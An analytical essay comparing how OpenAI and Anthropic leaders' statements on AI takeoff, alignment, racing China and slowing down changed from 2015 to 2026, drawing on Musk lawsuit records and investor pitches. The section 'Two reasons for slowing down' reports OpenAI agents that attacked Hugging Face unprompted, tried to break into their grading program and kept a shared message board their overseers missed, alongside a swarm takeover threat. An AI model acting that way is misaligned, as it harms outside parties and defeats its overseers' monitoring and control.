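This comparison uses nine texts, four from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. The OpenAI texts are its 2015 founding statement, its 2023 strategy statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman's July 2024 opinion piece in The Washington Post, and the 2026 essay *An Alien Mind* by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Anthropic texts are its 2023 statement on AI safety, Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, his early 2025 interview with the Chinese technology newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, and his two 2026 essays, *The Adolescence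 of Technology* and *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

| Text | Takeoff | Alignment difficulty | Rival | Recommended course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2015 | Arrival of human-level AI is hard to predict | No estimate, but great damage is possible | None named | A leading nonprofit lab that shares its research |
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Slow takeoff is safer, and likelier if AGI comes soon | Serious, and needs new techniques | An unnamed autocratic regime | Gradual release, with a coordinated slowdown at critical points |
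| Altman, July 2024 | Rapid progress, with no view on takeoff | Hardly discussed | Authoritarian governments, chiefly China's and Russia's | A US-led coalition that builds more data centers and sets the rules |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Progress could run on into recursive self-improvement | Not solved well enough to keep scaling at full speed for long | Other AI systems that could attack | Voluntary slowdowns and shared safety requirements |
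| Anthropic, March 2023 | Rapid progress | Unknown, anywhere from easy to impossible | None named | Safety research on frontier models, and perhaps a halt if the evidence is bad |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Very fast, but not overnight | Mostly set aside in an essay about benefits | Authoritarian countries | A clear lead for a coalition of democracies |
| Amodei, early 2025 | The critical years are 2026 to 2030 | Uncertain, with no conclusive evidence of danger | China | Export controls, with part of the lead spent on safety |
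| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may build its successors in one to two years | Serious, but disaster is not the default | The Chinese Communist Party | Export controls, with at most a slight slowdown |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement is starting | Safety work is falling behind | The Chinese Communist Party | A slowdown no larger than the lead over China |

Amodei wrote four of the five Anthropic texts, so comparing those four can show how one person's views changed. The OpenAI texts can't be used this way because they were written by the company, its chief executive and its chief scientist. Pachocki, the chief scientist, dates his alarm to a night in mid-2023, when early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would live to see machines smarter than people. That was a year before Altman's opinion piece and three years before Pachocki's essay.

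### OpenAI and the stock of unused chips

OpenAI's founders argued for a lead before they had published any view of takeoff or alignment. They wrote in 2015 that nobody could tell when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a careful project that got close to AGI first, and to assist it.

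By 2023 OpenAI had a more specific reason to move early, which it called the compute overhang. An AI model's capability depends heavily on how many chips its developer trains it on, and chipmakers keep producing chips even if nobody trains a larger model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run uses 100,000 chips and the available stock quadruples every year. Developers who keep up with the stock train on 400,000 chips after one year and 1.6 million after two, and they can study the first system before building the second. If everyone waits two years, the first developer to resume can go from 100,000 chips to 1.6 million in one step. The most powerful system arrives at the same time either way, but after the wait nobody has experience with the intermediate one.

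OpenAI preferred short timelines and a slow takeoff, partly because it expected developers to find it easier to coordinate if AGI came early.

The argument is strongest if developers can't affect the supply of chips. If chipmakers build fewer chips when AI companies stop buying them, waiting leaves a smaller stock of chips and a smaller jump in AI capabilities. A developer that helps expand the supply also increases the danger it is warning about.

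In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking investment to expand the world's chipmaking capacity, which might cost as much as $7 trillion. Critics contrasted this with the previous year's statement. They argued that someone who fears a large stock of chips when AGI arrives shouldn't try to enlarge it.

OpenAI's defenders can answer that an overhang consists of *unused* chips, and that OpenAI meant to use its chips as soon as it had them. This answer holds for training runs, but it is weaker once AI systems can do research, because a company can then move chips from serving customers to running automated researchers. Ten times as many chips could run roughly ten times as many researchers, so a larger stock would speed up the takeoff even if no chip had ever been idle.

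The fundraising is hard to reconcile with the overhang as a reason for haste, though it doesn't show that OpenAI never believed in the overhang. Five months later, Altman gave a different reason. In The Washington Post, he described a choice between a world in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. He wanted America to build far more data centers and power plants, but did not explain why the growing stock of computing power, which had been a worry in 2023, no longer was.

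This is the clearest case in OpenAI's record of a stated reason disappearing while the conclusion stayed the same. It is only moderate evidence against the view that safety arguments followed beliefs about risk, because an opinion piece about who will control AI has little room for a theory of takeoff, and Altman may have had an answer that he didn't publish.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) uses the stock of chips to argue that the United States has room to slow down. He argues that the main American advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, which matters more than a few months of research, and that computing power increasingly speeds up research as AI improves. OpenAI's 2023 argument treated the ability to jump ahead after a wait as the danger of waiting, whereas Parrack treats a similar ability as a kind of insurance.

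### OpenAI's chief scientist asks for a slowdown

By September 2026 the recommendation had also changed. Pachocki expected from internal results that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, according to the extract in *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum. He called for "extreme caution" and wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, though he thought the situation called for broader measures. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his judgment that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also wanted labs to show they met safety requirements before scaling up, according to *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026) in Brazil's Exame.

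He gave a new reason for continuing to train advanced models at all. He argued that AI systems are becoming better than people at breaking into computers, so OpenAI needs its best models to protect critical infrastructure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarized the essay point by point in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, and called cyber defence the main argument left for scaling.

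*我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), objects that this is a standard arms-race argument and cancels the rest of the essay. The columnist argues that if OpenAI must be fastest and everyone must slow down, only the first will happen. The column ends by advising China to keep its own pace, so this conclusion serves the columnist's own case. Pachocki did say that the need for defence cannot excuse reckless progress. Whether that limit would restrain OpenAI depends on how good the defender's model has to be. OpenAI could slow down when others do if defence needs only a model about as strong as the attacker's, but not if it needs a clear advantage.

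Pachocki admits that reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, one of OpenAI's main safety tools, is becoming less reliable, but he still hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment. The columnist also raises an objection that is harder to answer, asking how people can check the work of automated researchers they can't understand.

On the same day, OpenAI reported on its progress in automating research. According to Fortune (2026), its researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

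OpenAI's chief scientist asked for caution about recursive self-improvement while his company announced steps toward it. His stated beliefs about risk had become more pessimistic, and his advice had shifted toward slowing down, as one would expect. This supports the view that safety arguments followed beliefs about risk, but so far the evidence covers only advice.

### Anthropic and the lead over China

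In 2023, Anthropic worried that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or nations would deploy untrustworthy systems, but it named no rival. In October 2024, Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. Most of the essay is about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and peace, and his case for a lead is mainly about who would hold power.

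The safety reason came a few months later. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls after warning about racing for years. Amodei answered that the two views were compatible. He thought that if the United States and China were level, both would rationally keep going and nothing would stop them. He called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". But with a two-year lead, he thought, America could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. He thought export controls were the best way to get that lead, because the alternative was to accelerate, which would leave less time to be careful.

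He also told Schneider that he had held this view for a long time and was only now talking about it. He had already made much of the case for a democratic lead in an essay the previous October, so the main new idea was using up some of that lead.

Amodei continued to support export controls after DeepSeek's success. Many people took that success as a sign that the controls had failed, but he wrote that it made them even more important. His argument can seem immune to evidence, since a weak Chinese model would presumably have counted as evidence that the controls were working.

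Amodei's explanation was more specific. The cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling about fourfold a year, and he thought DeepSeek's model roughly fit that trend. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, but he argued that the controls were always meant to stop a Chinese company from getting a million, not to stop purchases on the scale of DeepSeek's. His case for the controls would be much weaker if Chinese developers matched the best American models without close to a million chips.

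Anthropic's leaders sounded fairly hopeful about alignment in this period. In his newsletter *Import AI 431*, co-founder Clark (2025) called himself an optimist about both the pace of progress and people's ability to align AI, though he added that success wasn't certain.

In January 2026 Amodei's warnings grew stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his belief that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. In a passage copied into Glenn Lockwood's online notes, he said AI systems might be only one or two years from building the next generation by themselves. But he still considered a substantial slowdown unworkable, because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought democracies could make a slight one possible by denying chips to autocracies.

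Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as an attempt to position his company as the only one that voices its worries publicly. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Both readings may be right, since a company can advertise a view it has long held.

In July 2026 Anthropic was still asking for a longer lead over Chinese rivals. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company wanted tighter export controls because those rivals were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. Two months later Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

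Commercial interest doesn't easily explain why Amodei talks about China so much more than his competitors do. *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) of an article in The Guardian, describes Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as seeing the contest more in business terms and says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind rarely discusses China in public. All four run companies that would gain if Chinese models disappeared, so if commercial interest determined their arguments, they should sound more alike. Differences in customers and political strategy could explain some of the variation, but Amodei's own convictions probably explain some of it too.

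### Two reasons for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gives two reasons for changing course. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. He thinks this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that developers must pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

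The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack had nothing to do with their task. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei concedes that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

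His first reason, that AI was starting to build AI, is weaker evidence that he was following the facts, because he had predicted it in January. Someone who expects this within a year or two has little reason to change his policy when it begins, unless it comes sooner or looks worse than he expected. It did come somewhat sooner. The Hugging Face attack was more of a surprise, and readers of the January essay could not have confidently predicted it. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and that the company noticed only after the attack. He thinks people were right to become much more alarmed, given what they had believed about alignment and about how carefully labs supervise their models.

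The political situation had changed too. Alberto notes that a resignation from Anthropic had just put safety concerns in the news and two American companies now dominated the frontier. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all expressed support soon after the essay came out. Amodei was asking for a slowdown just when his rivals might agree to one, so the timing fits the explanation that competition had constrained him about as well as it fits a change of belief.

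Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including to the training process, to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

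The agreements he has in mind, Kumari reports, range from bans on particular dangerous uses to limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He wants each to be either verifiable or narrow enough that a cheater would not gain an overwhelming military advantage. He expects a general limit on the pace of AI to be much harder to get.

#### Whether a pause made sense in 2023

In 2026, Amodei argued that a pause had made "little sense" in 2023 because researchers could learn so little from the models of the time. Anthropic had already used a similar premise in its 2023 statement to justify working on frontier models.

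Even if the premise is true, extra time could have been useful in 2023. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei himself listed useful safety work on earlier models, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles). Governments could have used the time to write laws, and companies could have used it to improve their security. Amodei now counts public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and that could also have happened in 2023.

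This argument also has no natural stopping point, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. Amodei names deception and cyberattacks among the abilities that make the difference, but he described them as a threshold only after models had crossed it.

#### The limit set by China

In the essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because if they slow by more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he warns that Chinese developers would run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing", and that if they escaped those risks they could dominate democracies militarily. The first warning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, in which an American company's agents have just attacked another company and Amodei admits to similar incidents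 at his own.

The size of the lead determines how much slowing Amodei's rule permits. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese companies kept their current pace, the lead would be gone after 12 to 14 months, and the slowdown would have added six or seven months for safety work. Amodei writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Taken literally, his rule doesn't allow even one extra year unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

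The same article gives a reason to think China would slow down somewhat. Chinese labs learn a lot from American models, and without that help they would be about 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies released new models later, Chinese ones would have less to copy.

Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that the Biden administration used the same language. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough. She concluded that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better", and warned that the need to get ahead first could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

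In 2025 Amodei suggested giving up six months of a two-year lead, or a quarter of it. A quarter of today's lead would be less than two months. In September he allowed democracies to give up the whole lead, a larger share, but he did not commit them to any particular amount.

Between January and September, Amodei went from advising a slight slowdown at most to advising a deliberate one, but his support for a lead over China did not fall. As alignment looks harder, a national lead should matter less for its own sake. Amodei can reply that the lead now has a different use, because it allows time for the slowdown. This change of reason would be suspicious if he had first thought of it in September, but he had given Schneider the same reason a year and a half earlier.

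### What the earlier texts said in advance

The early texts contain several conditions for changing course, and most are vague.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that at some point the leading developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. It did not say how to tell when that point had come. Its 2018 promise to help a rival was more definite, but it depended on how close the rival was to AGI, not on evidence of danger.

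In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said its response would depend on how hard alignment proved to be, and allowed for a halt if the outlook was close to hopeless. It gave no test for deciding which situation applied. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published later that year, came closer to providing one. Under the policy, Anthropic would hold back training or release if its safeguards did not match a model's measured abilities, a promise it later weakened.

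Amodei told Schneider on ChinaTalk that he was skeptical of cooperation with China, but that a "truly convincing demonstration" of imminent danger to civilization might make it possible. The existing arguments worried him, but he thought they were nowhere near strong enough to make two superpowers stop. He said people who wanted a pause should first find convincing evidence of the danger, and he expected to learn a lot over the next year to year and a half.

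The Hugging Face attack came about 17 months later, and his essay about two months after that. He had described in advance the kind of evidence that would matter and roughly when it might arrive, and he changed his position when something like it did, which is hard to explain as pure pretext.

However, an attack that hurt nobody is far short of the demonstration he had asked for. He had also set that standard for a joint pause with China, while his September proposal was mostly for a slowdown among democracies, for which he had never stated a standard. A defender could say that a smaller step needs less evidence, but a critic could say that such a flexible condition would have let him slow down or carry on after almost any incident.

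Not everyone at Anthropic thinks the evidence supports the course Amodei chose, either. According to Axios, the researcher Jacob Coxon left in September because he thought both Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward systems that would be hard or impossible to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he believed it was trying its best.

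### What word counts can show

Two studies have tried to measure how the companies' language changed. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dated from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, counted how often each appeared per year and used software to find clusters of phrases. They also read the texts that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

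Only 16 of the 424 web articles used any form of the word "ethics", usually in passing. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. Words related to "safe" rose from 64 uses in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024, and "risk" rose from 45 in 2022 to 386 in 2024. The researchers conclude that OpenAI recast ethical questions in the narrower language of safety and compliance, which they call ethics-washing.

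The counts support the first conclusion better than the second. They are yearly totals, so some of the increase may only mean that OpenAI published more. Words also change meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017 and 122 times in 2024, but in 2017 it mostly meant the rule a trained system uses to choose its next action, and by 2024 it often meant governance. The totals alone don't show this shift, which Wilfley and her colleagues found by looking at the surrounding phrases.

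Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for excessive trust in technology as an answer to social problems. He took 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025, two each by seven technology executives and investors, and labeled individual sentences, for example as promising a near-perfect future or proposing a non-technological solution.

Each text's score is the weighted number of sentences per thousand words that support this outlook, minus the weighted number that oppose it. For example, if a 2,000-word essay has six sentences calling technology the main driver of progress, that is three per thousand words. Each of these sentences has a weight of 2, so together they add 6 points to the score.

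Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged risks and then justified, managed or played them down, usually in technology's favour. In the remaining text, a manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen acknowledged none. The highest and lowest scores both came after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Altman's two texts are both from 2024, and the second scored far higher than the first, an opinion piece on democracy.

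Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences need not reflect a change of belief, because authors write for different audiences and purposes. For example, Amodei's 2023 remarks about Anthropic's safety policy were among the most critical in the collection, while *Machines of Loving Grace* was much more optimistic about technology. But the remarks were about managing risk and the essay was deliberately about benefits, so his views may not have changed between the two.

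Even perfect counts would be weak evidence of motive, because sincere and insincere companies have reasons to use the same words. OpenAI's mentions of safety rose sixfold in the year after ChatGPT made it famous. The increase could have come from fear of its own models as they improved, or from a wish to reassure a growing number of customers and regulators.

Counting safety arguments also doesn't show what they are used to support, because "we must stay ahead to keep AI safe" and "we must slow down to keep AI safe" each count as one.

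## What private records add

A company can repeat a safety argument it doesn't believe in public for years, but its leaders would find it harder to keep pretending to each other. Outsiders can now check what OpenAI's leaders said in private because of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and its leaders, accusing them of abandoning a charity for profit. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that the evidence at the 2026 trial included hundreds of pages of emails, texts and meeting notes, along with the personal diaries of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. No comparable records have come out about Anthropic's founders.

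### Why private words count for more

People who work together have to tell each other roughly what they want. If OpenAI's founders had cared only about money, they could hardly have planned to make it while writing to one another about the fate of humanity. Emails are also dated, so a reader can see which reasons came before a decision and which came after.

But emails are also written for an audience. When Sam Altman wrote to Musk about AI in 2015, he was seeking help from a very rich man already known for fearing it. The founders also knew that other people might read their emails. In December 2018 Altman told Musk he would prefer not to put his thoughts on fundraising and hardware in an email. Brockman's diary had no intended reader, which makes it good evidence of what he felt on a given day, though not of what he went on to do.

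Each side in a lawsuit also publishes the records that help its case. If a sincere founder writes down a greedy thought one day in a hundred, the other side will find about ten of them to quote in three years of his diary.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) sets quotations from one of Musk's court filings beside longer extracts from the same notes. As quoted in the filing, Musk insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain essentially philanthropic. In the longer notes, he asks how to turn the nonprofit into something philanthropic that is also a "B-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. But OpenAI's own extract from Brockman's diary also omits a passage. The extract does include Brockman's admission about Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", which is stronger evidence because OpenAI chose to publish it despite the embarrassment.

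### Getting there before Google

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence, begins with a May 2015 email from Altman to Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, Altman wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit structure and start-up pay.

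This is the argument for staying ahead, including the premise that AI is inevitable, made seven months before OpenAI's public announcement. Altman didn't explain what was wrong with Google. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that, to reduce conflicts of interest, researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

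All of this would have appealed to Musk, so it is weaker evidence of sincere concern than if Altman had said the same to a skeptic. But the rules on pay and release would also have restricted Altman, so he had less reason to propose them if he was using safety only to win Musk over.

OpenAI's founding announcement named no rival, but in private the founders wrote constantly about Google and its AI lab DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." The founders expressed more fear of a rival in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if the fear were a pretext. But the fear was mostly about who would hold power, and much less about whether anyone could control the system.

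Other private remarks suggest that the announcement is poor evidence of belief. Musk told Altman that its whole point was to attract talented researchers. He also wanted it to mention $1 billion in funding, to avoid sounding hopeless compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. OpenAI later reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

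The founders' reasons for publishing their research were mixed too. In January 2016 someone sent Musk an essay warning that open publication could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that the essay's concern was a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise in AI capability, in which an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use published research to build an unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but he wrote that until then sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes."

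Brockman sent Musk a similar caveat two months later, in draft answers for a Wired fact-checker, but left out the part about recruitment. In 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, gave Musk a competitive reason for the same change. He warned that a lab too poor to compete with Google might only help Google by publishing. Both reasons favored secrecy, so we can't tell from OpenAI's later secrecy which one mattered more.

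### The 2017 dispute over control and funding

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. He listed four things OpenAI needed in order to be "in the business of building safe AGI":

- the best AI results each year,
- 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600,
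- more staff, and
- an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

None of the four was about safety. He estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, which was still far more than OpenAI's donors had given.

The next day, Brockman texted that he, Musk and Sutskever all suspected a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. Eight days later, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan for its AI industry. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed, and called this "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed completely and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project.

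China therefore came up as an extra reason for something the founders already favored, as often happens when people rationalize. But the worry about China came six years before OpenAI publicly warned about an autocratic regime, so OpenAI didn't invent it for politicians in 2023.

The founders then fell out over who would control the new company. By Brockman's account, Musk wanted more than half the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence on the board to fall to about a quarter. That September he set up a public benefit corporation as the proposed new structure, and OpenAI has published its registration. OpenAI also claims that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and surprised his co-founders by talking about his children controlling AGI. Those last two claims deserve less weight because they are his opponent's account of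 private conversations.

On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts." They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship." They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure that could let Musk become a dictator. They told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they expected their shares to make them money within a few years.

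Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to stay. They had risked losing their largest donor to raise a concern about the distant future, which is good evidence that the concern was sincere. But refusing Musk also protected their own position. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote in his diary that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Their confession about the shares is also a rare first-hand account of motivated reasoning, in which the two admitted that money had made them less careful about a question they considered vital.

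The quarrel exposes a weakness in the argument for staying ahead. A person can sincerely believe that the world is safer if a careful group leads, and then easily conclude that he should lead that group. Musk thought AGI would be dangerous if Hassabis controlled it, while Brockman and Sutskever thought it might be dangerous if Musk did and weren't sure about Altman.

#### The moral high ground

Brockman set out his own strategy in an email to Musk in January 2018. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool." To keep it, he wanted OpenAI to remain a nonprofit if possible and to work harder on safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also wanted governments to see OpenAI as a source of unbiased advice. He seems to have meant the warning, and he also saw it was useful.

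In the same email, he claimed that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. That belief made a lead look very valuable, since the leader would soon know how to use it. Nobody questioned the estimate in the published replies. Musk answered with Karpathy's analysis of how to fund a competitor to Google, and argued that attaching OpenAI to Tesla was the only path with any hope.

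Safety staff did get a say in at least one decision about money. That month OpenAI was considering selling cryptocurrency tokens, and Altman told Musk that the safety team had many concerns about it. OpenAI dropped the idea within weeks. Musk had also opposed it, because he thought it would ruin OpenAI's credibility, so the staff's objections may not have been decisive.

### What the trial added

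The most quoted line from the trial is a question Brockman wrote in his diary in 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

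That November, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie." Musk's lawyers presented this as a plan to deceive. OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining why he and Sutskever should refuse Musk's terms, which they never accepted. The full entry partly supports OpenAI, because Brockman also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt." But he expected Musk to say, correctly, that they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit company.

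These entries are strong evidence that money played some part in OpenAI's restructuring. They are much weaker evidence about whether the safety argument was sincere, because someone can want a billion dollars and also be afraid of AI.

In the same diary, Brockman tested Musk's beliefs by what he would give up for them. He noted that Musk would not put his own fortune into OpenAI because he would not give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman asked, "then why not?" Musk might have believed this and still thought more money wouldn't help, and he did tell his co-founders that OpenAI had no realistic chance against Google. But in February 2023 he texted Altman that "the fate of civilization is at stake", and he started xAI the following month. Musk's warnings and OpenAI's were about equally convenient for those making them.

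The court has not decided who was right about OpenAI's mission. In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and the judge accepted the finding. The verdict form published by The Decoder shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing.

Musk announced an appeal but had not yet filed it, according to *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary published on Mondaq some time after August 10. He had asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ended. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still proceeding, alongside court-ordered mediation.

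### What Anthropic told its backers

In material prepared for investors, which the press reported on in 2023, Anthropic predicted that the leading AI companies could soon be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." Some of Anthropic's early backers had understood that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities at all.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed this was an explicit policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen recalls a more specific version from an October 2022 conversation with Dario Amodei. As Branwen understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, waiting for a competitor to go first. The evidence for these assurances is uneven.

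| Claim | How well documented |
|---|---|
| Leaders will be too far ahead to catch | Press reports quoting the investor material |
| Moskovitz understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier | His own written remark, since deleted, which another person read and described |
| Branwen understood that it would release only second-best models | His own later account of one conversation |
| Nishad Singh, an early investor and former executive of the crypto exchange FTX, had the same impression as Moskovitz | A critic's second-hand report |
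| It was a working priority at the time and never a commitment | Remarks by Anthropic employees at a social event, as a critic remembers them |

Several people independently came away with a similar message, so Amodei probably said something reassuring. The dispute is over whether he described a plan or made a promise, which depends on his exact words, and nobody has published a note of them from the time.

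Critics in the AI safety community argue that Amodei made a promise and that Anthropic broke it in March 2024 by releasing Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier. They complain that Anthropic never announced a change of policy. Some suspect that Amodei told each audience what it wanted to hear, because worried philanthropists and profit-seeking investors both had money to offer.

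The reply is that the two statements are compatible, because a company can train the best model without selling it. Suppose Anthropic and one competitor are well ahead of everyone else, and each holds back some improvements. A newcomer spends $10 billion to catch up. The two leaders then cut their prices or release what they were holding back, and the newcomer goes bankrupt. Anthropic would then be too far ahead for newcomers to catch, even if it never sold the best model on the market.

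Investors in AI have accepted odd terms. In 2019 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had made clear to all its investors that they "should never expect a profit." That makes it more plausible that investors would put billions into a company that had promised never to release a better model than its main rival's, which critics find hard to believe.

Others defend Anthropic by pointing out that start-ups routinely exaggerate to investors, and that the money might otherwise have gone to a less careful company. They can defend the assurances this way only if they accept that the pitch was misleading.

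Both statements can be true if the promise was as narrow as Branwen remembers. Moskovitz seems to have heard a broader one, which is much harder to reconcile with the pitch. Amodei could have honestly changed his mind, since Branwen's conversation took place a month before ChatGPT launched and changed the market. But if he did change his plan, he owed an explanation to the people who had relied on the old one.

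#### An older argument for scaling fast

Other critics think the problem started before Anthropic existed. They rely on the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, where Amodei led work on large language models until he left to found Anthropic. According to Hao, he argued inside OpenAI in 2019 that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that it would increase its lead and have time for safety work. Some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually, but Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, at a time when a few dozen counted as large.

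OpenAI opened the resulting model, GPT-3, to outside developers in 2020. Hao reports that the release persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models and drew interest at Meta and in China. The critics conclude that Amodei's group sped up the race it claimed to fear. They also doubt that anyone else would have scaled up models so soon, because Google's leaders held back until ChatGPT came out.

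If Hao's account is right, Amodei was making the argument he gave ChinaTalk in 2025, that a lead allows time for safety, before he had a company of his own to promote. He is therefore unlikely to have invented it for Anthropic's benefit. It also means he was recommending speed when, by his own later account, models were too primitive for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Hao draws heavily on interviews, so hindsight may have affected what her sources remembered.

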